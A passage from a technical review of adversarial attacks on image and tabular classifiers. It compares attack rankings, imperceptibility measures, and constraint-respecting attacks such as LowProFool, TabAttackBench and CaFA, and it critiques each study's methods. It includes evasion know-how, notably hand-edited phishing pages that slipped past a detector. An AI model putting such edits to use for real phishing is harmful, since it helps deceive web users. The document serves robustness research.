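The seven datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), CIFAR-10, a set of phishing websites, the MalMem malware set, and two sets of network traffic, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. The four non-image sets have between 41 and 58 features. For each dataset, Sheatsley and colleagues attacked an ordinary network and one trained on PGD examples. They ran each attack for 1,000 steps in ten trials, although most attacks converged in fewer than 100.

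They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, close to 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On MNIST, rankings carried over poorly from one norm to another, especially between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Taking time into account changed the ℓ0 ranking considerably and the ℓ2 ranking more gradually, but had little effect under ℓ∞.

The effect of the dataset also depended on the norm. Rankings under ℓ0 were similar across most datasets. Under ℓ∞, the MNIST ranking carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST, as did the NSL-KDD ranking to UNSW-NB15. CIFAR-10 rankings did not carry over to any other dataset under any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's much larger number of features, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the images and the trained network also differ.

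Adversarial training changed some rankings almost completely. The study's ten best attacks on the ordinary MNIST network, measured with an ℓ2 budget that excluded running time, had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An attack that works very well on an undefended network can therefore be a poor test of a defence.

### Which components helped

To find out why rankings changed, Sheatsley and colleagues compared pairs of options for a single component, such as two losses on a particular dataset. They made 1,690 comparisons, and 1,536 passed a strict test of statistical significance. The effect size, which is more informative, is the share of matched results in which the first option came closer to the PEA, so 50% means no advantage.

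Attacks that used a change of variables did worse than those without one in all 86 significant comparisons. Attacks without a saliency map did better in 131 of 187. In the comparisons between losses, attacks that directly followed the true class's logit, with no loss function, won 47%, and those using cross-entropy won 34%. Steps shaped for ℓ∞ won 163 of 205 comparisons and sometimes beat ℓ2 steps even when the perturbation budget was measured in ℓ2.

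Adam performed best in half of the 503 optimiser comparisons, and plain gradient steps performed best in a third. The leading attacks in AttackBench rarely use Adam, but many of them already have a good rule for reducing the step size. Adam may help most in attacks that lack such a rule.

Some of these preferences changed on robust networks. The study reports the effect size for robust networks and its change from ordinary networks. Subtracting the change gives the effect size for ordinary networks.

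| Comparison | Dataset | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy better than DLR | CIFAR-10 | 51% | 96% |
| No saliency map better than DeepFool's | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy better than no loss | MalMem | 26% | 69% |
| No random start better than a random start | MalMem | 55% | 90% |
| No loss better than DLR | NSL-KDD | 93% | 57% |

Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy did better on robust networks partly because the PGD examples used in training were made with the same loss. In Croce and Hein's tests of AutoAttack, DLR did better on average, but some of the defences they attacked made the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Which loss works better therefore seems to depend on how the defender trained the network.

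The evidence on JSMA's saliency map is mixed. By the 1% threshold on MNIST, ℓ0 attacks almost always did better with DeepFool's map or no map than with JSMA's. Yet the paper's discussion of the component tests says that JSMA's map is likely to beat DeepFool's in the same setting. Both statements could be true, because the component tests measure area over all budgets, but the two results give little guidance on which map to choose.

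A random start, the only difference between BIM and PGD in this scheme, was better in 51 of 83 significant comparisons. It worked poorly for ℓ0 attacks because the initial noise uses up most of the perturbation budget, and every successful ℓ0 attack with a random start changed at least 60% of the MNIST pixels. In AttackBench, the Foolbox version of BIM scored higher than the Foolbox version of PGD on all five CIFAR-10 networks, averaging 94.6% against 91.2%, though their default step sizes may also differ. Neither study tests the main use of a random start, which is to run PGD many times and keep the best result, as Mądry and colleagues did.

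## Success and sparsity measured on tabular classifiers

Tabular classifiers read records such as loan applications, medical measurements or descriptions of websites. The records in the studies below have 5 to 86 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. One column may hold an amount of money, another a number of days, and another a category such as occupation. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, point out that these features, unlike pixels, are not interchangeable, and that it takes expert knowledge to tell whether a record has been altered.

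The columns must share a common scale before a single ε can apply to all of them. Min-max scaling maps the smallest value in a column to 0 and the largest to 1. Categories are usually converted to numbers by one-hot encoding, because numbering them 1, 2, 3 would give them an order they do not have. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others.

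### One record under an ℓ∞ step

Suppose a loan applicant is 35, earns 80,000 and is employed. Ages in the data run from 20 to 80 and incomes from 0 to 200,000. The table shows an FGSM step of ε = 0.3 with gradient signs chosen for the example.

| Column | Original | Gradient sign | After the step | After rounding the categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | + | 0.55 | 53 years |
| Income | 0.40 | − | 0.10 | 20,000 |
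| Employed | 1 | − | 0.7 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 0 | + | 0.3 | 0 |
| Unemployed | 0 | − | 0 (clipped) | 0 |

The attack raises the applicant's age by 18 years and cuts their income by three-quarters, but leaves them employed. A category column must move by more than 0.5 to round to the other value, so no ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 can change the category. At ε = 0.6, the three columns would become 0.4, 0.6 and 0, which round to "self-employed". If the gradient for "unemployed" were also positive, rounding would put a 1 in two columns, which is not a valid category.

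Rounding also cuts the step from four changed columns to two, and its ℓ2 length from 0.6 to 0.42. The label may change back, because the classifier might be reacting to the fractional values 0.7 and 0.3, which no real record contains. A success rate computed before rounding can then be too high.

Changing a category always has an ℓ2 length of √2 ≈ 1.41, because one one-hot column falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) note in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that changes to numerical features can often fool a model at a much smaller distance. An attack that minimises ℓ2 therefore tends to avoid changing categories, even when a real applicant could easily change one.

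### Four measures of how noticeable a change is

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) proposes four numerical measures. Lower values are meant to indicate a less noticeable change.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | The ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance from the original record | Whether the new values are plausible |
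| Sparsity | The number of changed features | The size of each change |
| Deviation | The distance after allowing for the spread and correlation of the features | Whether the altered record is itself unusual |
| Sensitivity | Each numerical change divided by that feature's standard deviation | Changes to categories |

Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, √(δV⁻¹δᵀ), where δ is the change to the record and V is the covariance matrix of the data. Raising height and weight together gives a smaller value than raising one and lowering the other, because the two usually rise together. But the formula measures the length of the change, not the distance of the new record from the centre of the data. For example, if two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, moving a record from (−1.5, −1.5) to (1.5, 1.5) is a change of Mahalanobis length 4.24. That is well above the usual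 95% outlier threshold of 2.45, although the old and new records are both only 2.12 from the centre.

Sensitivity divides each change by the feature's standard deviation, so it penalises changes to features that vary little. A change of 0.3 counts as 3 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and as 1 when it is 0.3. The printed formula adds these values over all numerical features, but the reported results look more like averages. On a 0–1 scale, no standard deviation exceeds 0.5, so moving all 30 features of the Breast Cancer dataset by 0.3 would give a sum of at least 18. The reported value for FGSM is about 2.

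None of the four measures accounts for what a feature's value means. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, gives the example of changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed. Only one feature changes, but the applicant is now a worse risk, so a model that rejects the loan may be right.

Feature counts are also specific to a dataset. A count of 7.5 is nearly every feature in the Diabetes dataset, which has 8, but a quarter of those in Breast Cancer. Percentages only partly solve this, because they depend on whether original features or encoded columns are counted. In the 2024 study, the Adult income dataset has 4 numerical features and 8 categorical ones, which are encoded as 98 columns. An attack that changes only the 4 numerical features has changed 33% of the original features but 4% of the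 encoded columns. Changing a category counts as one feature or two columns.

### LowProFool and the features an expert checks

LowProFool, the attack that Ballet and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to leave the most closely watched features alone. It gives each feature a weight vᵢ based on the absolute correlation between that feature and the label, as a stand-in for how carefully an expert would check it. It then minimises

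L(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂,

where t is the target label and λ sets the importance of staying unnoticed. After each gradient step, the attack clips every feature to its range in the data. At the end it returns the successful version with the smallest weighted norm.

Suppose a bank's model would approve a loan if the applicant's scaled income rose by 0.2, or if the scaled number of pets rose by 0.5. With weights of 0.9 for income and 0.1 for pets, the weighted norms of these changes are 0.18 and 0.05. LowProFool's objective would favor changing the number of pets, although that perturbation has 2.5 times the ordinary ℓ2 norm.

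Ballet and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks for four credit datasets, with 250 test records from each. They dropped unordered categories and treated other discrete features as continuous. The distances are averages over successful attacks.

| Dataset | Success: LowProFool | Success: DeepFool | Success: FGSM | ℓ2: LowProFool | ℓ2: DeepFool | Weighted: LowProFool | Weighted: DeepFool |
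|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 0.344 | 0.210 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 58.8% | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0% | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool had the smaller weighted norm on all four datasets, and DeepFool had the smaller ℓ2 norm and the higher success rate, so each attack did better on the norm it minimises. The weighted norm is a fair measure of what people would notice only if experts check features in proportion to each feature's correlation with the label, which the study did not test.

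Ballet and colleagues' implementation or choice of budget seems a likelier cause of FGSM's poor results in their study than their own explanation, that the method reaches its limits on tabular data. FGSM's successful perturbations on German Credit had a mean length of 19.7, about 40 times the distance from a record to its nearest neighbour. Later studies had far more success with FGSM on the same dataset.

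### The 2024 study

He et al. ran five attacks on logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier (LinearSVC) and a small multilayer perceptron (MLP). FGSM and PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, while DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and LowProFool searched for small ℓ2 perturbations. LowProFool ran only on the two datasets without categorical features. The table shows success rates on the MLP.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | LowProFool |
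|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.2% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 45.2% | 84.5% | – |
| German Credit | 79.0% | 76.6% | 78.7% | 62.0% | 80.7% | – |
| COMPAS | 81.1% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 72.1% | 80.5% | – |
| Diabetes | 75.3% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 71.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Breast Cancer | 97.4% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 82.8% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

For all 15 combinations of dataset and model, the highest attack success rate is within 2.7 points of the model's clean accuracy. This is probably because the attacks changed nearly every prediction, including the wrong ones. All five tasks have two classes, so changing a wrong prediction makes it right, and the attack then counts as a failure. If so, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool succeeded on almost every record that the model had classified correctly, and the success rates of 97% on Breast Cancer and 73% on Diabetes reflect the models' accuracy rather than their resistance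 to attack.

The Carlini–Wagner results on LinearSVC support this explanation. On Adult, the attack's success rate was 14.8%, close to the model's clean error of 14.7%, and its mean ℓ2 distance was 0.0006, so it evidently changed almost no labels. He and colleagues suggest that LinearSVC's hinge loss makes the attack ineffective. The attack's search was also limited on every model to at most 10 iterations and 10 search steps, far fewer than in Carlini and Wagner's own tests.

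#### Changed features and distances

Each cell below gives the mean number of changed features on the MLP, followed by the mean ℓ2 distance.

| Dataset (numerical features) | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | LowProFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (4) | 3.69; 0.57 | 3.69; 0.57 | 3.09; 0.19 | 4.74; 0.96 | – |
| German Credit (5) | 4.42; 0.59 | 4.33; 0.58 | 4.73; 0.44 | 6.00; 1.13 | – |
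| COMPAS (4) | 3.92; 0.52 | 3.90; 0.51 | 3.81; 0.25 | 3.99; 0.46 | – |
| Diabetes (8) | 7.54; 0.79 | 7.63; 0.80 | 8.00; 0.21 | 7.54; 0.29 | 7.55; 0.60 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 29.84; 1.42 | 29.86; 1.47 | 29.81; 0.28 | 29.84; 1.54 | 29.95; 1.71 |

FGSM and PGD changed the same number of features on the two linear models, as one would expect for a linear score, and their counts differed by less than 0.1 features on the MLP.

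All five attacks changed nearly every numerical feature, so the counts barely distinguish them. On Diabetes, Carlini–Wagner changed all 8 features and FGSM changed an average of 7.54, which makes FGSM look slightly less noticeable by feature count alone, but its perturbation was almost four times as long. FGSM probably left a few features unchanged only because they were already at the end of their range.

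Most of the changes on the three mixed datasets were to numerical features. FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner never changed race, sex or marital status in Adult. He and colleagues attribute this to the one-hot encoding, since nothing in the attacks' design protects these features. For FGSM and PGD, rounding alone can explain it, because a one-hot value moved by at most 0.3 rounds back to its original value. The reported ℓ2 distance of 0.57 is also consistent with this, since moving four numerical features by 0.3 each gives 0.6, whereas moving all 102 columns by that amount would give about 3.

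DeepFool does not limit individual changes, and it did alter categories. When attacking the MLP on Adult, it changed race in 10% of records, sex in 5% and marital status in 17%. DeepFool seeks a minimal perturbation, but in one record from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, it changed the person's age from 80 to 18, their number of prior offences from 0 to 38, their length of stay from 0 to 799 and their race from Caucasian to Native American. It also left the age category at "Greater than 45", which contradicts the new age.

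LowProFool still perturbed the important features in the two Diabetes records that He and colleagues examined. Glucose and body mass index had the largest weights in the logistic regression model. In one record, LowProFool raised glucose from 86 to 199 and body mass index from 30.2 to 67.1, while Carlini–Wagner needed to raise them only to 136 and 43.2. The penalty on important features was evidently too weak here, at least with λ = 0.5. The study's averages also omit the weighted norm that LowProFool is designed to minimise.

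### TabAttackBench

A year later, *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 11 datasets and four models: logistic regression, an MLP, and the transformers TabTransformer and FTTransformer. TabTransformer uses attention to relate a record's features to one another, and FTTransformer first turns every numerical and categorical feature into a vector. The attacks were FGSM, BIM (repeated FGSM steps without a random start), PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, with Gaussian noise as a baseline.

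The benchmark tested budgets from 0.01 to 1 on features scaled to between 0 and 1. The table shows the budget at which FGSM's success rate stopped rising noticeably.

| Dataset | Numerical + encoded category columns | Logistic regression | MLP | TabTransformer | FTTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6 + 99 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Electricity | 7 + 7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| COMPAS | 8 + 50 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
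| Higgs | 28 + 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| house_16H | 16 + 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| jm1 | 21 + 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| BreastCancer | 30 + 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| WineQuality, white | 11 + 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| WineQuality, red | 11 + 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| phoneme | 5 + 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 + 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

A budget of 1 does not restrict the attack, because every feature can take any value in its range. At a budget of 0.07, attacks succeeded against the Higgs models by changing each feature by at most 7% of its range.

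#### Which attacks succeeded

FGSM, BIM and PGD generally succeeded more often than DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. On Higgs, house_16H, phoneme and MiniBooNE, the success curves of FGSM, BIM and PGD were nearly identical, so the extra steps of BIM and PGD gained little. PGD did better than the others against the transformers on BreastCancer. Every attack did well on Electricity, where even Carlini–Wagner reached nearly 100% success on three of the four models. Elsewhere Carlini–Wagner sometimes did little better than noise, but its search was again limited to ten rounds of ten steps.

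The benchmark's success rates also include errors the model made without any attack. Logistic regression classified 63.7% of Higgs records correctly, so an attack that did nothing would score 36.3%. On BreastCancer, where the MLP's accuracy was 97.4%, the same attack would score 2.6%.

BIM's success rate against FTTransformer fell at the largest budgets, dropping from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE. An optimal attack's success rate cannot fall as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the iterations to 20.

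#### Why DeepFool had the best balance

He and colleagues combined the four measures into an Imperceptibility Score, the equally weighted harmonic mean of the share of features changed, the share of outliers, ln(1 + ℓ2 distance) and ln(1 + sensitivity). A lower score means a less noticeable attack. They compared each attack with Gaussian noise, which never had a success rate above 65.9% or a score below 0.181.

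FGSM, BIM and PGD mostly succeeded more often than the noise, but their perturbations were no harder to notice. Most DeepFool results were better than the noise on both measures. Carlini–Wagner results fell into two groups, both hard to notice, but only one was successful.

The score's weakness is that the smallest values dominate a harmonic mean. He and colleagues chose this mean so that a deficiency in one measure would stand out, but small values are good here, so one very good value can outweigh three bad ones. Suppose an attack changes every feature, turns every record into an outlier and moves each record by an ℓ2 distance of 1, but has a sensitivity of 0.01. Its score is about 0.04, far better than the noise threshold. The printed formula gives four times the harmonic mean, but 0.15 is still below the threshold. An attack that fails and changes nothing also looks excellent. On phoneme,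 Carlini–Wagner changed no features of the records it used against logistic regression, and the paper describes this as exceptional proximity.

DeepFool still does better than the ℓ∞ attacks on the separate measures. On the numerical datasets, it typically changed 17% to 80% of features, while FGSM, BIM and PGD changed about 80% to 100%. On Adult, its mean ℓ2 distance was between 0.30 and 0.41, compared with 0.64 to 1.96 for most ℓ∞ results. It produced outliers there in 20% to 46% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the ℓ∞ attacks. The advantage was smaller on BreastCancer, where DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also had high outlier rates, from 67% to 93%.

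As in the earlier comparisons on images, DeepFool's advantage comes partly from giving the ℓ∞ attacks the same budget for every record, which here is large enough for success to level off. Searching for the smallest ε that succeeds on each record, as AttackBench does, would make the ℓ∞ attacks look less noticeable.

#### PGD's changes to categories

On the neural networks, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner changed at most 1% of the category columns in Adult and COMPAS, while PGD changed about half of them. PGD's random start is a more likely cause than its projection step, to which He et al. attribute the difference. The start adds a random number between −ε and ε to every column. Clipping then returns a column that was 0 to 0 if the number is negative, and a column that was 1 to 1 if it is positive, so about half of the columns keep a fractional change.

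The distances are consistent with this. At ε = 1, random changes to half of Adult's 99 category columns would have a root-mean-square length of √(99/6) ≈ 4.1. The reported mean for PGD on the MLP is 4.42, and changes to the six numerical features could account for the difference. PGD therefore mostly added noise to the encoding and did not find useful new categories.

That distance is also too large for the stated budget. The paper gives 0.3 as the common budget for its imperceptibility results, but changing 105 columns by at most 0.3 each cannot produce a distance above 3.07. The reported distances fit the budgets that He and colleagues chose separately for each model, including a budget of 1 for PGD on the Adult MLP. On BreastCancer with FTTransformer, PGD's distance of 2.11 was six times BIM's 0.34. The paper attributes this difference to PGD's optimisation, but the separate budgets were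 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM.

### Does the type of model matter?

He and colleagues describe logistic regression as the most vulnerable model on numerical data and the transformers as more robust on mixed data. The budgets at which FGSM's success rate levelled off give this only limited support. On Adult, it levelled off at a budget of 1 for TabTransformer, but at 0.3 for both FTTransformer and logistic regression. On Electricity, it levelled off at a smaller budget for the three neural networks than for logistic regression. These budgets don't measure how high the success rate was, so they cannot settle how the models rank in robustness.

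In their other 2025 study, He and colleagues report exact success rates for FGSM and PGD on an MLP, a TabTransformer and a soft decision tree. A soft decision tree sends each record down several branches with different weights, so the whole tree has a gradient. Each cell lists the FGSM rate first and the PGD rate second.

| Dataset | MLP | Soft decision tree | TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8%; 95.8% | 92.0%; 81.8% | 80.2%; 76.6% |
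| Phishing | 94.6%; 96.8% | 80.6%; 83.4% | 99.8%; 99.8% |
| German Credit | 98.7%; 89.5% | 100%; 95.4% | 90.5%; 87.8% |
| Electricity | 59.6%; 62.6% | 55.0%; 61.8% | 54.6%; 61.8% |
| Pendigits | 77.0%; 85.4% | 73.4%; 85.0% | 74.0%; 73.2% |
| Covertype | 92.4%; 95.0% | 99.0%; 99.8% | 91.8%; 90.5% |

No model type was consistently the most robust. TabTransformer resisted the attacks best on Adult and worst on Phishing, and the differences between datasets were larger than those between models. FGSM beat PGD in 7 of the 18 comparisons, although both had a budget of ε = 0.5. PGD took ten steps of ε/10, so a feature could move by the full ε only if its gradient never changed sign. Longer steps might have reversed some of these results.

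The same study shows that outlier rates depend heavily on how they are measured. It measured deviation in the compressed representation of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to encode and reconstruct records. FGSM produced no outliers on Electricity by this measure, while *TabAttackBench* reported rates between 60% and 88% for the ℓ∞ attacks. The two studies also scaled the features differently, so their perturbation budgets are not equivalent.

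Tabular foundation models classify a new record by comparing it with labelled examples supplied as input. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, also have poor robustness. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared an optimised ℓ∞ attack with random noise of the same budget on network-traffic records. On one dataset at ε = 0.5, the attack succeeded against XGBoost, a conventional tree-based model, 64.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for noise. On the other dataset, noise at the larger budgets fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did. A high success rate there indicates that the model is sensitive to any change, so it is weak evidence of the attack's quality.

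### The missing test of JSMA

None of these comparisons of attacks on Adult, German Credit and similar tables includes JSMA, although the 2024 study describes it in its background section. The tests cover four ℓ∞ and ℓ2 methods and LowProFool. None of these limits the number of changed features, so the tests cannot show how few features an attacker needs to change. Sheatsley and colleagues ran a simplified JSMA on phishing, malware and traffic records, but it chose one feature at a time, so it is not a direct substitute for the original.

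One-hot encoding would affect JSMA and FGSM differently. A JSMA step of +1 changes a category column from 0 to 1, which rounding leaves intact, but rounding would undo an FGSM step of 0.3. However, the original JSMA moves both features of a pair in the same direction, so it could switch a new category on without switching the old one off, leaving the record in both categories.

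## Tabular attacks that must produce valid records

The comparisons on Adult, German Credit and similar tables counted an attack as successful if the classifier mislabelled the altered record, even if the record's columns contradicted one another. An attacker who has to submit a loan application or put a website online needs a record that could exist. This requirement lowers success rates, often by more than half, and affects how many features an attack changes.

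### The rules a record must satisfy

Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rule. Mutability rules specify which features an attacker cannot change, such as a date of birth. Structural rules set the type and range of each column, so a count must be a whole number and a one-hot category must contain exactly one 1. Relational rules link several columns, such as requiring total debt to equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt.

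The table shows a loan record before and after an FGSM step of ε = 0.1 on scaled features, assuming the gradient is negative in every column.

| Column | Rule | Original | After the step | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (20–80) | fixed | 40 | 34 | 40 |
| Open accounts (0–24) | whole number | 5 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Mortgage (0–500,000) | none | 150,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Card debt (0–50,000) | none | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
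| Total debt (0–500,000) | mortgage + card debt | 160,000 | 110,000 | 105,000 |

An attacker can easily keep the age fixed and round the number of accounts. The debts are harder to fix. All three fell by a tenth of their range, but the total is now 5,000 too high because the ranges do not add up as the debts do. Correcting the total would put it 55,000 below its original value, a change of 11% of its range, which exceeds the 10% budget. The correction could also change the label back.

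The relation also limits how sparse the perturbation can be, because a valid record cannot differ from the original in only one of the three debt columns. For example, an attacker who lowers the mortgage must also lower the total or raise the card debt by the same amount.

### How often published attacks consider validity

Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 considered validity in some form, but only 13 covered all three kinds of rule.

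| Kind of rule | Papers that considered it |
|---|---|
| Structural | 38 (72%) |
| Mutability | 33 (62%) |
| Relations between columns | 28 (53%) |
| All three | 13 (25%) |

These figures probably overstate how often published success rates exclude invalid records. The review counts a paper if it considers a rule anywhere in the attack's design or evaluation, and it leaves out papers that only test models with existing attacks. Of the 28 papers that dealt with relations, 19 enforced them explicitly, usually with handwritten rules. Thirteen relied on methods such as generative models, which learn what typical records look like but do not guarantee that a new record is valid. The review cites one study in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

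An attack can also produce a valid record for which the new label is correct, as when it changes a loan applicant's status to unemployed. Only six of the 53 papers tried to preserve the true label.

### CaFA

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) is an attack that learns relations from the training data, so nobody has to write them by hand. It then alters a record with a version of PGD designed for mixed features and uses a logic solver to fix any relations the alteration broke.

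#### Learning relations from data

CaFA learns denial constraints, a type of rule from database research. Each lists conditions that cannot all be true for a pair of records. With M for mortgage, C for card debt and T for total debt, a possible rule is

not (M < M′ and C < C′ and T > T′).

The rule forbids one applicant from owing less than another on both the mortgage and the cards but more in total. After the FGSM step, the loan record has debts of 100,000 and 5,000 and a stated total of 110,000. It breaks the rule when compared with an applicant who owes 102,000 + 6,000 = 108,000, but not with one who owes 110,000 + 8,000 = 118,000. These constraints compare values without doing arithmetic, so they cannot express that two columns add up to a third. They detect a wrong total only if the comparison record produces a violation.

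Ben-Tov and colleagues allow each rule a violation rate of up to 1% in the training data because a single malformed record could otherwise eliminate a useful rule. They keep the 5,000 highest-ranked rules and, for each rule, compare the altered record with one training record.

A set of rules can be judged by its completeness, the share of genuine test records that satisfy every rule, and its soundness, the share of deliberately corrupted records that the rules reject. On a bank marketing dataset, the 5,000 rules had a completeness of 88.3% and a soundness of 75.1%. An older method, Valiant's algorithm, produced 51,000 rules with a completeness of 99.1% but a soundness of only 7.9%.

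#### Altering the record

TabPGD, the gradient attack in CaFA, changes each numerical feature by at most ε times its range, with ε = 1/30. In the loan example, the mortgage could change by up to 16,667 and the age, if it were not fixed, by up to two years. The number of open accounts could not change, because one account is more than a thirtieth of the range. After each step, TabPGD rounds features that must be whole numbers. The limit does not apply to categorical features. For these, TabPGD adds up the gradients from all steps so far and selects the category with the largest total, which keeps the one-hot encoding valid.

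An extension called CWL0, adapted from Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack, reduces the number of changed features. It runs TabPGD, scores each feature by multiplying its gradient by its change and dividing by its range, then freezes the lowest-scoring feature at its original value. It repeats this with the remaining features until the attack stops improving or reaches 30 rounds. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the size and number of changes to approximate the attacker's effort, so they don't have to estimate the effort of changing each feature.

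#### Projecting it back onto the rules

If the altered record breaks a learned rule, CaFA frees some of its features and uses the solver Z3 to find values for them that satisfy every rule. It frees the least constrained features first and uses binary search to free as few as possible, up to half of the record's features. The new values must also stay within the attack's limits on how much the record may change. Z3 does not consider the classifier when it chooses these values, so they can undo the attack.

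#### Success before and after the validity check

Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked multilayer perceptrons on three datasets with 10 to 13 features. They compared CaFA with ordinary PGD and two earlier attacks designed to handle constraints. CPGD adds a penalty for broken rules to PGD's loss, and MOEVA is a genetic search that needs no gradients. Each cell gives the share of altered records that the model misclassified, followed by the share that were both misclassified and consistent with the learned rules.

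| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100%; 0.3% | 100%; 4.9% | 100%; 3.5% |
| PGD, then projection | 95.8%; 2.3% | 30.9%; 14.1% | 65.1%; 8.5% |
| CPGD | 99.4%; 3.4% | 100%; 10.9% | 100%; 25.4% |
| MOEVA | 57.0%; 43.5% | 26.7%; 8.8% | 58.1%; 20.5% |
| TabPGD | 99.8%; 19.3% | 77.1%; 9.9% | 86.6%; 16.3% |
| TabPGD, then projection | 78.5%; 67.0% | 54.5%; 28.4% | 72.6%; 32.5% |
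| TabPGD with CWL0 | 94.0%; 47.4% | 78.1%; 16.0% | 87.5%; 20.4% |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then projection | 63.5%; 58.5% | 44.7%; 27.3% | 65.2%; 32.4% |

PGD caused a misclassification every time, but at most 5% of its results were valid. It had a far looser budget than TabPGD, which partly explains both figures. On the phishing data, projection lowered TabPGD's raw success by 21 points because some predicted labels changed back, but it more than tripled the share of valid successes.

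The paper's formula for success rate divides by all test records, including the 11.0% that the bank model misclassified without any attack. The success rates of 10.9% for CPGD and 8.8% for MOEVA on the bank dataset are therefore weak evidence that these attacks found valid perturbations.

The next table gives the mean number of changed features among valid successes.

| Attack | Phishing (10 features) | Bank (11) | Adult (13) |
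|---|---|---|---|
| TabPGD | 5.54 | 6.17 | 4.44 |
| TabPGD, then projection | 5.52 | 6.67 | 5.09 |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 2.07 | 2.90 | 2.32 |
| TabPGD with CWL0, then projection | 3.07 | 4.07 | 3.19 |
| MOEVA | 2.03 | 2.78 | 5.95 |

With projection, the sparse attack changed about one more feature on average. Part of this increase may come from which records were averaged. Without projection, the average covers only records that happened to be valid already, and these may have needed fewer changes.

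Sparse perturbations are also more likely to be valid before any repair, because they leave most relations in the record unchanged. On the phishing data, CWL0 raised the share of valid successes from 19.3% to 47.4% without using the learned rules. The need for valid records therefore favours sparse attacks over dense ones, even though repairing a sparse perturbation makes it slightly less sparse.

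MOEVA changed fewer features than CaFA on two datasets, but it changed them by much more. On the phishing data, its largest change to a numerical feature averaged 20% of the feature's range, compared with 2% for the full version of CaFA with CWL0.

#### Stricter rules, lower success

The success rate depends heavily on which rules define validity. When Ben-Tov and colleagues used the weaker rules from Valiant's algorithm, the full attack with CWL0 had a valid success rate of 87.8% on the bank data, compared with 27.3% under denial constraints. They also compared sets of denial constraints and found that valid success fell from about 78% to about 30% as the quality score, which combines completeness and soundness, rose from 13% to 80%.

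Earlier work by Sheatsley and others found success rates of at most 60% under Valiant's rules on the phishing data and concluded that constraints make models more robust. CaFA reached 87.6% in the same setting, which suggests that the earlier rates were low partly because of the attacks used. But the much lower rates under denial constraints show that good rules restrict an attacker considerably. Imperfect rules can distort the success rate in either direction, since they reject some records that could exist and accept some that could not.

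Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether they could carry out the attacks on 11 real phishing pages. They altered each page by hand to match the features the attack had computed. Up to six of the 11 pages (about 55%) then evaded their detector. For one page, they made the web address one character longer, removed a digit from it and added an email function to a part of the code that never runs. The page looked the same and still worked.

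In this small test, CWL0 without the learned rules did as well as the full attack, because the rules had missed subtle relations between the proportions of different types of link on a page. Some of these relations involve sums, which denial constraints cannot express.

### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

If an analyst can write down the relations between columns, the attack can use them directly. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) allows these rules to include sums, products and ratios. Its method, CAA, runs a gradient attack first, then a slower search on the records for which the gradient attack failed.

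#### Penalties and repair

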